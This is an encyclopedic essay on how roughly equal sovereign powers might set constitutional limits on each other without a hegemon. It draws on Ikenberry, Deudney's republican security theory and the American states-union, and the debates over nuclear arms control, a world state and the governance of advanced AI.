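# Constitutional limits among sovereign powers without a hegemon, and the control of dangerous technologies

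## Anarchy, hegemony and constitutional limits

Constitutional limits among sovereign powers are standing rules that states, with no government above them, set for one another on what each may hold or do. Such rules are of interest because some technologies, such as nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), can harm people everywhere, whichever country builds them. Several states can develop each of these technologies, and no authority can make them stop. A state that holds back alone may only give a rival the advantage.

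### The basic terms

Scholars of international relations call the absence of any authority above states anarchy. Kenneth Waltz, who gave the most influential modern account of the idea, defined it as the lack of a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Henry Nau quotes that wording in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters with his fellow political scientists Jervis and Schweller. Within a country, the police may use force and private citizens mostly may not, but every government claims the right to use force against other countries on its own judgement. Anarchy in this sense does not mean disorder, since it is compatible with trade, diplomacy and long periods of peace.

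Hierarchy is order that comes from subordination to one ruler, as in an empire or a despotism. Its largest form would be a world state, a single authority over all present states with a monopoly on war-making weapons. A world state would end anarchy, but everyone on earth would then depend on that authority's restraint.

A hegemon is a state so much stronger than the others that it can set and uphold the rules largely by itself, while the others keep their own governments and armies. The United States after the Cold War is the clearest case. In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), G. John Ikenberry put the American share of world military spending in 2009 at about 43 percent, and its share of great-power military spending at about 64 percent. Hegemony comes in degrees, and nineteenth-century Britain, the other usual example, never had such a lead. Even at Britain's height, France and Russia each spent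 more on arms.

The absence of a hegemon describes how power is distributed among states, but tells us little about the rules between them. Ikenberry distinguishes the two, and the Cold War illustrates the difference. The world had two dominant powers throughout, yet relations between them ranged from intense confrontation to negotiated peace. Systems without a dominant power are not unusual. A historical survey he cites, covering 7,500 years, found balanced and unbalanced distributions of power about equally often.

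### What makes a limit constitutional

A constitutional limit is a standing rule on what power a state may hold or use. It binds strong and weak states alike, and no single party can easily change it. An ordinary treaty promise can fall well short of this. If two states promise to keep missiles away from their common border for ten years, the promise covers one strip of land, binds only those two states, and then expires.

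The constitutional limit is more general and would cover, for example, every missile above a certain range, wherever any party might put it. It resembles what the political scientist John Ruggie, cited in Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called "generalized" principles, which set out proper conduct for a whole class of actions. The limit is also entrenched, meaning that a party cannot drop or rewrite it whenever its interests change. And it applies even to the strongest party, whereas most international rules fail to constrain the strongest states. The norm against intervening in other states' affairs is general and old, but Stephen Krasner, whose work Ikenberry discusses, found that great powers have violated it systematically in every era since 1648.

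A rule counts as a constitutional limit, whatever its legal form, if it still constrains a state that has just gained an advantage. States may well write such a limit into a treaty, but most treaties contain none.

### Ikenberry's three kinds of order

The idea that relations between states can have constitutional features owes much to Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000). He studied how states rebuilt order after great wars through the settlements of 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945, and sorted the resulting orders into three kinds by how they organise and restrain power.

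In a balance-of-power order, states restrain the strongest state by arming themselves or forming alliances against it. The alliances are temporary, and every state guards its freedom of action. The restraint lasts only as long as the opposing force does.

In a hegemonic order, one state sets the rules and enforces them with threats and rewards. It can draw on its army, capital and technology, and on access to its markets. According to hegemonic stability theory, such an order weakens as the leading state declines.

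A constitutional order uses agreed institutions to restrict what any state can do with an advantage. Ikenberry writes that such orders "limit the returns to power", and he compares them to elections. A party that loses an election in a settled democracy can accept defeat and try again because it does not expect the winner to abolish it. States that lose in a constitutional order can likewise treat their losses as limited and temporary, so they have less reason to fight the outcome or to arm against it in advance.

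In his later book Ikenberry renamed the three balance, command and consent, and set out how they differ:

| Kind of order | Source of authority | Purpose | Ranking among states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power (balance) | State sovereignty | Preserving each state's autonomy | None; the great powers are equals |
| Hegemonic (command) | Material power | The interests of the dominant states | Rulers and subjects |
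| Constitutional (consent) | The rule of law | Creating public goods | Sometimes leaders and followers |

The word "sometimes" in the last row allows, at least in theory, for an order of consent that has no leader.

These are ideal types, and real orders mix them. Ikenberry holds that an order resting only on balance or coercion has no constitutional character, but that other orders can be constitutional to varying degrees. He finds traces of constitutional character in the 1815 settlement. He thinks an institutional bargain was within reach in 1919, and he blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and clumsy use of American power. The fullest case is the order that the United States and the other industrial democracies built after 1945. Even then, the United States tried to bind the others to commitments while keeping as much freedom of action as possible for itself.

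### Founding an order and sustaining it

All of these orders began with a victory. The winner of a great war suddenly has much more power than other states. Ikenberry says it can then dominate them, abandon them, or turn its temporary lead into a lasting order. To do the last, it must first convince the weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

It does so through a trade in which the leading state accepts limits on its power and forgoes some immediate gains. In return, weaker states join institutions that suit the leader and will still suit it after its lead has shrunk. *Constitutional Politics in International Relations* (1998), an earlier article by Ikenberry, describes a constitution in the same way, as a gambit in which a leading state limits its own power so that secondary states will agree to limit theirs.

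Ikenberry expects the trade to succeed more easily when power is very unequal, because the leader then has more restraint to offer and the others have more to fear. If he is right, roughly matched powers are unlikely to found a constitutional order, because none has a windfall of power to trade away and none fears the others as Western Europe feared American domination or abandonment in 1945. Waiting for another great war to produce a victor is not a realistic option, because the combatants would have nuclear weapons.

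But founding an order and sustaining it are separate problems. An order might need a hegemon to start it and then manage without one. Equal powers might also agree on limits and then fail to keep them. Ikenberry associates Robert Keohane with an earlier school of thought that expected institutions to matter most after hegemony, when they keep cooperation going as the leader declines. Ikenberry himself is mainly interested in how orders are founded.

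His evidence on survival is weaker than it first looks. He relies on the fact that the Western order outlived the Soviet threat, when many observers expected NATO, the American-led military alliance, to weaken and old rivalries to return. But American predominance grew in those same years, so while the case is good evidence that an order can outlast its enemy, it provides very little evidence about whether one can outlast its hegemon.

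The hegemon has also behaved less steadily than the theory suggested. Ikenberry concedes that George W. Bush's presidency puzzled him. The strong version of his earlier claim was that the United States had bound itself too tightly to break free, and the Bush administration then tried to break free. A weaker version, that a president who tried would suffer for it, held up better, since that administration retreated in its last years. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), which revisits the book, he discusses the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the American-led order. Ikenberry (2018) wondered in *International Affairs* whether this was a "crisis of transition" for an order that had relied on American power for seventy years.

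Randall Schweller thinks the idea of binding the strong is confused. In his view, as Jervis and colleagues report it, institutions are either tools of strong states, which can bind only the weak, or independent bodies, which lack the power to bind the strong. Robert Jervis grants much of this, agreeing that an institution will not stop leaders who decide that their vital interests require breaking a rule. But he argues that institutions influence leaders earlier, by shaping habits, expectations and the tools available to them. In his example from inside states, the British, German and American armed forces neglected chemical weapons in the 1920s and 1930s, so when war came these weapons were much less attractive than they would have been after years of investment. He also thinks NATO is much of the reason Germany has no nuclear weapons, though he adds that the policy was essentially American.

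Jervis's argument is strongest for dangerous technologies, because a cabinet can decide on war overnight but cannot use an arsenal that nobody has built. Schweller proposed testing the dispute by watching whether states depart from the rules more or less often as the hegemon declines. Nobody could yet run that test on the American-led order in 2002, when American power was near its peak.

Some writers would now welcome the end of hegemony. In *Never Again Should a Sole Superpower Anchor the Liberal International Order* (2025), Dalmia argues that an order with a single champion is inherently unstable, because a power without checks becomes overbearing even when it is a democracy. She proposes that a federation of several liberal democracies share that role, but leaves open how the world would get there. Because only democracies could join, the federation would also exclude Russia and China,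 whose agreement is needed to control nuclear weapons.

### Why nuclear weapons and AI raise the problem

Nuclear weapons gave the problem its present form. No state has been a hegemon in nuclear arms since the Soviet Union built an arsenal to match the American one, and a war between two such arsenals would also harm countries that stayed out of it. Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2006), argues that technological change has widened the area within which people must avoid the extremes of both anarchy and hierarchy, and that in the nuclear era security requires mutual restraint on a world scale. Fear of retaliation provides some restraint, since neither superpower attacked the other. But Jervis, in an older passage that Schweller quotes back to him in the letters of Jervis and colleagues, declined to call that a regime, because each side's immediate self-interest explains it well enough. Fear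 of retaliation also does not limit the size of arsenals or keep more states from wanting their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tries to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and it places its heaviest restrictions on states without them. A world government might do better, but Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, asks how anyone could create one without the violence and rigid hierarchy that Deudney wants to avoid.

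The declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, but it also praised what AI could do for human wellbeing. Natorski classes AI with electricity and the steam engine as a general-purpose technology, one with many uses and effects throughout an economy. This makes AI harder to limit than warheads, because a state that accepts a limit may give up income and medical research as well as military strength. The state must also trust that its rivals are giving up as much, although the compute (specialised chips and data centres) that trains a dangerous system can also be used for harmless ones. By mid-2025 Natorski could list many international frameworks on AI, most of them soft law, meaning commitments without legal force.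 He also cited a United Nations advisory body's finding that no comprehensive and representative global framework existed, and only a few states took a steady part in the most important efforts.

### Two questions

For such limits to be stable, powers of comparable strength would have to keep observing them with no hegemon to uphold the rules and no world state to punish a breach. Ikenberry thinks this depends heavily on democracy. In his view, democracies are more credible partners because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can get a hearing, and he attributes the modest results of the 1815 settlement largely to the undemocratic governments involved. Nau, in the letters of Jervis and colleagues, emphasizes shared standards of legitimacy, which need not be democratic. His example is the Holy Alliance, which the conservative monarchies of Austria, Prussia and Russia formed in the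 nineteenth century. If Nau is right, a group of democracies and autocracies still faces a difficulty, because its members do not share standards of legitimacy.

The limits may also need democratic legitimacy, a right to rule that rests on the consent, representation and control of the people affected. An arrangement might not last without it, if people will not keep obeying rules they had no say in. Even an arrangement that lasts might need it to be justified. For example, a pact among a few governments could keep the peace for a century, and the billions of people living under it could still question those governments' right to decide.

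## Republican security theory and the American states-union

Unlike Ikenberry, who asks what a victorious state will do with its power, Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, starts from the danger of violence. He asks what arrangements would protect people from it, whoever is strongest. He calls his answer republican security theory because he takes it from older writers on republics. A republic in his sense is a set of institutions for preventing rule by one person, and it may well block what a majority wants.

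### The argument of *Bounding Power*

In the book's first chapter, which a blogger excerpted in *Deudney* (2008), Deudney writes that insecurity "results from the absence of restraint on violent power". He uses "violence" to mean harm to the human body, and he ranks protection from it above every other political good.

On this definition, anarchy and hierarchy both fail because they leave someone unrestrained, whether a neighbour who wants to attack or a despotic ruler. Thomas Hobbes thought people should accept an absolute ruler to escape anarchy. John Locke answered that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than a person exposed to 100,000 separate individuals. Deudney thinks both dangers are real.

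The danger of anarchy depends on what Deudney calls violence interdependence, the degree to which people in an area can violently harm one another. This interdependence rises with the reach, speed and destructive power of weapons. Deudney calls a situation with no authority and intense violence interdependence a "first anarchy", which he considers incompatible with security. A "second anarchy" has weaker interdependence, and people can tolerate it. The states of Europe lived in a second anarchy for centuries because armies moved slowly and conquest was difficult. Industrial weapons and railways made that anarchy more dangerous in the nineteenth century. Today a nuclear missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, so the area of intense violence interdependence covers the planet.

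Republican security theory distinguishes restraints that come with the material setting from those that people have to build, a distinction Inoguchi highlights. Distance, mountains and seas used to provide much of the restraint. As technology removes these natural restraints, people must replace them with political ones over the same area, which is why Deudney, in *Bounding Power*, wants a mutually restraining world government.

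Deudney calls an order of mutual restraint a negarchy. It uses devices for stopping action, such as vetoes, divided command, and armed forces that check one another. He cites the American politician John C. Calhoun, who wrote that the power of acting makes a government and the power of preventing action makes a constitution. A world government of this type would not be a world state. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig contrasts Deudney's plan for nuclear weapons with the view that only a world state would be enough.

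The argument shows at most that people need such restraints, not that they will get them. Its account of the past is also open to dispute. Reilly (2020), in *The Long View*, a review from 2007, points out that the Andes are as broken up by mountains as Greece, yet by the sixteenth century they had one of the most centralised empires in history. This counts against Deudney's use of geography to explain why some regions had republics and others had empires, but it does not affect the claim that longer-range weapons make anarchy more dangerous.

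Reilly also notes that some empires, such as Rome and Han China, were durable, widely accepted and not heavily armed against their own subjects. Deudney could reply that their subjects' safety still depended on the ruler's character. But the examples suggest that hierarchy varies more than Deudney's argument allows, and that some people might reasonably prefer a mild empire to a dangerous anarchy.

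### Montesquieu, the *Federalist* and Kant

Deudney regards the theory as a recovery of old ideas. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that foreign armies destroy small republics and internal corruption destroys large ones. He proposed a confederation, in which several republics defend themselves together while each stays small enough to govern itself.

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay took up this remedy in the *Federalist*, a series of essays published in 1787 and 1788 under the shared name Publius to win support for the proposed American constitution. They did not expect shared values to keep the states at peace. In a passage that Bruscino quotes, Publius ridicules the "visionary or designing men" who thought that trading republics would never fight one another. If the states stayed separate, they would quarrel over land and commerce as European states did.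 This anarchy would lead to despotism within the states, because each would raise a standing army for protection and the army would strengthen its rulers.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant also called for republican governments and a federation of free states, but he expected the members to keep their sovereignty, with no common power over them. Deudney prefers Publius as a guide because the Americans went further and limited the members' arms. According to Reilly, Deudney thinks modern students of international relations split this tradition, with realists, who emphasise power and conflict, keeping its concern with violence and liberals keeping its concern with interdependence.

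### How the union divided power

*Binding sovereigns* (Deudney 1996) describes the usual picture of world politics as hierarchy within states and anarchy between them. Deudney's main historical case, the American union from 1787 to 1861, fits neither category. *The Philadelphian system* (Deudney 1995) examines this case in detail. The union had no monopoly of legitimate violence, so it was not a state in the full sense, but its members had given up too much autonomy for it to be a system of independent states.

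The thirteen states had good reason to fear disorder. Settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania had fought over the Wyoming Valley, which both states claimed. In 1786 indebted farmers in western Massachusetts rebelled under a retired officer, Daniel Shays, and the state's militia refused to suppress them.

The Constitution took some powers from the states and left them the rest. Bellia and Clark (2020) explain in *The International Law Origins of American Federalism* that under the law of nations, a state kept full sovereignty except for what it clearly and expressly surrendered in a binding document. By that rule, the American states kept what they had not given up, including their own courts, their own criminal and property law and, in the South, slavery. The table shows how the powers that mattered most for security were divided.

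| Matter | The union | The states |
|---|---|---|
| War and treaties | Congress declares war; the president makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present | No treaties; no war without the consent of Congress, except under invasion or imminent danger |
| Regular troops | Congress may raise an army, but may fund it for no more than two years at a time | None in peacetime without the consent of Congress |
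| Militia | Congress may call it out to enforce federal law, put down insurrection or repel invasion | Appoint the officers and train the men |
| Amendments | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress may propose them | Three-quarters of the states must ratify; no state loses its equal vote in the Senate unless it agrees |

Several of these rules were constitutional limits by the standard of the previous section. They applied to Virginia as much as to Delaware, and no single state could change them.

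The militia was the most unusual part of the design. It consisted of free white men who kept arms at home and served part-time under officers from their own state. Madison estimated in the *Federalist* that the country could support a regular army of 25,000 to 30,000 men at most. He argued that if a president turned that army against the states, nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose it.

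The union also depended on the militia to enforce its laws. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rose against a federal whiskey tax in 1794, George Washington had only a few thousand regulars, who were occupied in Ohio. According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The Tree of Liberty* (2025), he called up fifteen thousand militiamen from Pennsylvania and neighbouring states and easily crushed the rebels. So the union could act against a rebellion in one state if enough of the others were willing to help.

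Daus-Haberle (2021) argues that this dependence on the militia restrained presidents. The militia was a popular body, loyal to the states and accustomed to deliberating, and Congress could make a president rely on it by declining to authorise a large regular army. The restraint could also obstruct a lawful war. In 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused the president's call for militia to fight Britain.

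The framers divided the decision to fight, but they left command in the field to one person. Some of them considered copying the Roman republic, which had two consuls of equal rank. They decided against it partly because of Cannae, the battle in which Hannibal destroyed a Roman army under divided command.

The Constitution gave every state two votes in the Senate, whatever its size. Madison wrote that this equal vote recognized the sovereignty the states retained and was a means of preserving it. State legislatures chose the senators, and some tried to instruct them how to vote and to recall those who disobeyed. The practice failed, and national parties gradually weakened the Senate as an assembly of states.

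Ikenberry's theory raised doubt about whether roughly matched powers could found a constitutional order. No American state was a hegemon in 1787. Virginia, the largest, had about a fifth of the population at the first census, and because the states had won their war together, none had a victor's advantage to trade away. They agreed on limits mainly because they feared one another, rebellion and the nearby European empires. The union is one clear example of an order founded without a hegemon, though its founders had recently been subjects of the same king.

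### Slavery, expansion and civil war

The equal votes in the Senate had protected small states against large ones. As the North's population grew faster and the free states gained control of the House of Representatives, equal Senate votes came to protect slave states against free ones. Every new state brought two more senators, so for decades Congress admitted states in pairs, one slave and one free, to preserve the balance. Maine joined in 1820 and Missouri in 1821 under such an arrangement. Deudney likens these compromises to the treaties by which European states divided territory.

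Pairing could continue only while both sides had land to make into new states. The historian David Potter, whom Deudney quotes, called the result the "supreme paradox" of the years before the war. Northerners who saw the union as a nation opposed most plans to enlarge it, while southerners who denied it was a nation wanted to extend it across the hemisphere.

California joined as a free state in 1850 without a slave state to match it. In 1854 Congress let the settlers of Kansas decide whether to allow slavery, and armed bands from both sides fought over the territory. Minnesota and Oregon then joined as free states. In Deudney's account, the South's position now seemed beyond recovery unless the union expanded into the Caribbean.

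Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of the territories, and southern states began to leave the union. A peace conference in Washington in early 1861 proposed constitutional changes to keep them in, but it failed. The Constitution had no clause on withdrawal, and the two sides settled the matter by war. The founders had meant the states' control of their own forces as a guard against despotism, but it also gave the seceding states the beginnings of an army.

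The North's victory restored the union by force and changed its character. Deudney cites the historian James McPherson, who observed that "the United States" was a plural noun before the war and a singular one after it.

### Did the union depend on its circumstances?

Deudney concedes that the union owed something to conditions particular to its time and place. The most obvious is geography. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *1776* describes how the ocean and the British navy gave the colonies a safer neighbourhood than European states had, so they could rely on militia for a limited and cheap defence. A country that shared a land border with a great power could hardly have done the same.

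But the states did have foreign powers nearby. Britain held Canada, Spain held Florida and much of the West, and influential people in Vermont discussed a British protectorate before their state joined the union in 1791. These powers were close enough to make union attractive, but their presence on the continent was too weak for the states to need a large army. Later events also suggest that isolation mattered. Deudney attributes the growth of presidential power at the expense of Congress to the country's increasingly intense competition with the rest of the world.

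A union of the whole planet would have no foreign neighbours, and so would need no army against them. But it would also lack the foreign threat that helped unite the American states, and would have to rely on its members' fear of one another and of the weapons themselves. The analogy is further weakened because the American states had very few regular troops when they gave up the right to keep them in peacetime, while the nuclear powers would have to limit arsenals they have relied on for decades.

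The importance of culture is harder to judge. The states shared a language, a legal tradition and a habit of electing assemblies. Reilly thinks Deudney greatly underrates these common traits. Deudney accepts Kant's remark that even a nation of devils could maintain a republic if they were intelligent enough. Reilly objects that institutions of mutual restraint need honest officials and some public spirit, and that many failed states have had "splendid constitutions".

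Deudney argues that the founders built their restraints because they knew and feared anarchy. The colonists' shared culture was largely English, but it did not prevent their war with England or keep settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania from fighting each other. By 1861 North and South had also shared a constitution for over seventy years, and they still fought the bloodiest war in American history. A common culture is therefore not enough for a lasting union. It might still be necessary, but this single case cannot settle the question because the states had a common culture from the beginning.

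### What the union's collapse implies

The union, the theory's best historical example, broke down in the kind of war between its members that it was meant to prevent. On a strict view, this refutes the theory. Constituting America's *Foresight on Consequences of World War I*, an essay by Bruscino, concludes more mildly that the union "mostly worked" because the great majority of disputes among the states never led to war. The union also lasted longer than the comparable European arrangement, the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers consulted one another after 1815. The Concert broke down in the Crimean War after about forty years.

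The American states-union's record of seventy years of peace and one civil war might be acceptable for states with muskets and cannon, but for states with large nuclear arsenals, one failure could be worse than all the wars such a union had prevented.

The union's collapse counts against the idea that dividing power is enough to keep the peace. Its vetoes, written constitution and separately commanded forces were all still in place in 1860. But the way it failed also suggests what puts such an order at risk. The balance depended on the number of members on each side, and the union kept admitting members. The founders had also left slavery to the states, although it divided the states more deeply than any other issue. An agreement among nuclear powers would run a similar risk if newly armed states kept joining one side, or if it left out the dispute most likely to cause a war.

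The Center for the Study of Federalism's *The Philadelphia System and International Federalism* reports that Cruz Marquis and Christopher Coyne reject applying the model internationally. The founders did not propose doing so. Bruscino finds that Publius might have accepted a wider confederation in principle, but went no further.

### The criticism concerning empire

Other critics object that Deudney celebrates the freedom of republics in his history but overlooks the people they conquered. The Dutch fought Spain for their independence and took colonies in the Americas and Southeast Asia. England's republican government seized Jamaica in 1655. The United States drove Native nations from their land while slavery spread across the South. The critics argue that conquest and slavery supplied the land and wealth that citizens' liberty depended on, so they do not regard either as a lapse from republican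 principle.

Deudney's account of the frontier is open to criticism because much of the land Americans bought from France was home to Native nations, who were no party to the sale. He writes that Americans met their hunger for land "through migration and purchase", and contrasts this with the popular imperialism of ancient Athens. The balance between free and slave states gave southern leaders a further reason to want territory, since they needed new slave states to keep their share of votes in the Senate.

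Native nations had no place in the union's division of authority. Ablavsky (2019) uses as an epigraph a later judicial statement that the union and the states were the only sovereigns within the country's borders. Enslaved people were in an even worse position, because the Constitution counted three-fifths of their number when allotting House seats, and this increased the power of the people who held them.

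Deudney acknowledges some of this in the 1995 article, noting that many Native peoples had extensive participatory democracy and that American aggression against them casts doubt on the theory that democracies do not fight one another. But he treats slavery as a relic of an earlier, illiberal society, which is difficult to accept because the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

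A better reply follows from the theory itself. If unrestrained power is dangerous wherever it exists, a republic that restrains power only among its own members will be dangerous to everyone else. The history of conquest fits that prediction and is a reason to extend the restraints to everyone. Inoguchi complains that Deudney draws on Western thought and neglects similar ideas in the histories of other countries. That complaint also concerns the theory's narrow range and does not refute its central claim.

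The reply is less convincing where people live under an order without being members of it. Enslaved people lived inside the union, and its restraints protected their owners. A limit agreed among a few nuclear powers could cover the whole planet and still leave most countries subject to its consequences, with no veto and no forces strong enough to check the members.

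## A nuclear union without a world state, and the case for a world state

Deudney's plans for a worldwide order of mutual restraint have become more modest. In *Bounding Power* he anticipated a "fully nonhierarchical, fully republican, world federal government", a phrase that Craig quotes. His later chapter *Nuclear One-Worldisms* proposes a confederal union whose members remain sovereign states, each with a right to withdraw.

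Deudney does not expect a world state to form, for reasons he gave in a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*. In the past, states formed when one group conquered its neighbours or when several groups joined against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy, but they have also closed the first route, because they make it easy for countries to destroy one another and very hard for any of them to conquer the rest. The second route is closed because the planet has no outside enemy. Deudney proposes building up restraints gradually while states dismantle their nuclear forces and slow them down. He thinks arms control already does this on a small scale, and doubts only whether it can go far and fast enough.

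### The parts of the union

The union would control all fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear bomb needs. Producing it is the hardest step in making a bomb, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. The union would therefore have to control civilian stocks and factories as well as warheads.

The members would also put their arsenals into recess, dismantling their weapons but keeping the capacity to rebuild them, and each would monitor the others' capacity. Deudney says this would "lengthen the fuse". An American or Russian land-based missile can now leave its silo within minutes of an order, and a president told of an incoming attack has to decide before the missiles land. If crews first had to collect warheads from a distant store and fit them to missiles, a false alarm could not start a war within the hour.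 Other members would see the work begin and have time to respond.

Two further measures would slow the development of new weapons. Under a ban on nuclear tests, a member could not be confident that a new type of bomb would work. Open laboratories would let foreign scientists see what a country's weapons designers were doing.

Concurrent authority would require more than one office or party to consent before anyone used the weapons that remained or any that a member rebuilt. In the United States today the president alone can order a nuclear strike. Luis Cabrera, interviewing Deudney, described a version from *Bounding Power* in which a global agency holds part of the launch codes and releases it only under agreed conditions.

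The most unusual part of the design is what Deudney calls correlative constitutionalism. Each state would write the limits into its own constitution, in parallel with the others. The United States might, for example, bar its president from ordering a strike without the consent of Congress, on condition that Russia adopted a matching rule for its president and parliament. Each government would then be bound by its own law, and the members would not need a common enforcer.

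A government planning a surprise attack would therefore have to remove material from a watched store, rebuild weapons in view of its rivals, obtain the consent of a second authority and break its own constitution. Any one of these requirements might not stop the attack, but together they would delay it and give warning.

The constitutional step looks the weakest, because it assumes that constitutions restrain the people who govern. In 2018 China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2, and in 2020 Russia changed its constitution so that Vladimir Putin could run for president twice more. Rulers who can rewrite their own term limits could presumably rewrite a clause on warheads. The other members would learn of a formal amendment, but a ruler might ignore the clause in secret.

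### Morgenthau and Wendt on a world state

Other writers agree with Deudney that nuclear weapons and anarchy cannot safely coexist, but conclude that only a world state would be enough. Hans Morgenthau, the most prominent American realist of the early Cold War, came to this view reluctantly. In 1947 he called a world state a potential "totalitarian monster". By 1960, after thermonuclear bombs and long-range missiles had arrived, he wanted all nations to merge into one state with a monopoly on the most destructive weapons.

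As Craig reconstructs his reasoning, no state will give up its last nuclear weapons unless it knows that its rivals have done the same, and this requires a body that can search every country and force cheaters to comply. A body that can do this to a great power is already a government. Morgenthau told a US Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament "is tantamount to the establishment of a world government".

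Yet he did not campaign for one. He thought that states compete in arms because they compete for power, so they would have to settle their political rivalry before they could disarm. Neither Washington nor Moscow would create an authority stronger than itself while the Cold War lasted. The United States could still disarm alone or conquer the Soviet Union, but he rejected both options. He recommended negotiation and modest arms control instead, and spent much of the 1960s opposing the Vietnam War.

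Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, thinks rivalry will itself produce a world state. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) guessed that one would emerge within 100 years, though he says his argument does not depend on the date. He describes two forces. The first is a struggle for recognition, in which people and groups fight until others accept them as subjects with their own standing. In a world of separate states, each state can decide that certain outsiders do not count and may be killed, without answering to them, so those outsiders have a lasting reason to resist. Wendt relies on Deudney for the second force, which is the tendency of anarchy to push military technology towards ever more destructive war.

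In Wendt's account, the world passes through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state. Each stage removes some sources of conflict and leaves others. Kant's federation would be one of the temporary stages, because a "rogue" great power could still use force without permission.

Wendt says a world state would require states to stop regarding one another as physical threats and start treating an attack on one as an attack on all. They would also need a procedure for making decisions about the use of their combined force, and no member could opt out of those decisions. Countries could still run their own economies and local politics. They could even keep national armies, which would carry out enforcement under contract, somewhat as members of NATO do. Wendt thinks the European Union is not far from meeting these conditions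 within its own region.

Wendt's historical evidence is a long decline in the number of independent political communities, from an estimated 600,000 in 1000 BC to about 200 today. This trend supports his claim less than it seems to. Wendt himself notes that the number of states rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up, and much of the earlier consolidation came through conquest, which Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have ruled out. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, denies that a world state is inevitable. According to Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, Shannon also thinks that Wendt's claim distracts from the choices that might make a world state possible.

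### Craig's objection to Deudney

Campbell Craig, a scholar at Cardiff University, uses Morgenthau's argument against Deudney's plan. He thinks that states will demand certainty that the others have disarmed, and that only a monopoly of force can provide it. In 1946, when the United States was considering international control of atomic weapons, its Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was too weak. At the time, the United States had a few crude bombs and the Soviet Union had none, whereas today a few weapons small enough to hide could decide a war. Craig argues that an arms-control body strong enough to find such weapons and disarm their owner would have to acquire the powers of a state, even if its founders didn't call it one.

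Craig also asks who would run Deudney's order. In a 2012 paper, Deudney and Ikenberry wanted the United States to promote democracy and strengthen global institutions, with the aim of a "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Craig concludes that the order would be American in practice, since no other liberal state has the means to establish it. He expects Russia and China to refuse to join, as Stalin refused the American plan of 1946, because joining would mean accepting American supremacy. If they stayed out and kept their arsenals, the liberal members would have to keep nuclear forces of their own, under central command, which would leave the world roughly as it is.

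Craig sees two ways to bring Russia and China in, and accepts neither. The liberal states could wait for them to become liberal, but that might never happen, and waiting is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is urgent. Or the United States could seek enough nuclear superiority to coerce them. That would risk the war everyone wants to prevent, and success would produce an American world state.

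These criticisms concern earlier versions of Deudney's plan, and correlative constitutionalism partly answers them. A union without a common enforcer has no central command for Americans to take over, and Russia and China would adopt the limits as their own law. Both could still suspect the inspectors, but they would give up much less than Craig supposed. However, the new design makes the demand for certainty harder to meet, because a union that cannot compel anyone can offer even less assurance than the order Craig criticised.

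States need more certainty about each other's weapons when they have fewer of their own. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, signed treaties to cut their arsenals without being sure that the other side had declared every warhead. They could because each kept thousands of its own, so a few hidden bombs would not have changed the balance. The Joint Chiefs' standard is reasonable for a state about to give up its last weapon, but a state giving up one-third of a large arsenal can accept much more doubt. Deudney's recessed arsenals are meant to preserve some of that tolerance for doubt at very low numbers, since a state that could rebuild its weapons would still have something to fall back on.

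### The danger of a world despotism

Deudney's main reply to the world-state school is that a world state would be no solution, because no one could escape it if it became despotic. People persecuted by their government today may be able to flee abroad, and other governments may shelter them or put pressure on the persecutor. Under a world state, there would be no other country to flee to and no other government to help. If that state also held the only powerful weapons, its subjects could not expect to overthrow it by force.

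He adds that a world government need not resemble an enlarged nation-state. It would have no foreign enemies, so it could do without the large armies and secretive executives of existing states, and its founders could deny it the means of oppression. Craig answers that someone must still prevent members from secretly building a bomb, and that whoever does so needs considerable power over them.

Craig acknowledges the danger of tyranny, but thinks it better to accept that a world state is necessary and then look for ways to restrain it. He proposes no restraints, which leaves the most difficult part of his case undone. Wendt's definition of a world state does little to rule out tyranny. It requires subjects to regard the state's monopoly of force as legitimate, which excludes rule by violence alone, but Wendt accepts that people have regarded even charismatic dictatorships as legitimate. He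 expects the final world state to recognise and protect everyone, though a state could meet his formal definition without doing so.

The national armies that Wendt would allow are a more practical safeguard, since they might resist a world government that turned on its members. But they could also help a great power defy a lawful decision, as the American state militias helped the South to secede. Deudney's recessed arsenals carry a similar risk, because a member's capacity to rebuild would protect it from the others but would also help it break out.

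### Recessed arsenals and the race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped to develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, examined this danger in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), when abolition had become a popular cause. He argued that a country can abolish its bombs but not its ability to make them. He compared asking who has nuclear weapons to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It did not really have one, he said, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. So the useful answer is how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. Schelling thought that India, with its experience, might need a few weeks or less.

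He also doubted that inspectors could find every hidden stock. Enough plutonium for one bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, or at the bottom of a well, where the water would shield it from radiation detectors. Probably only an informer would reveal it. A responsible government would therefore keep some material in reserve and assume that other responsible governments did the same.

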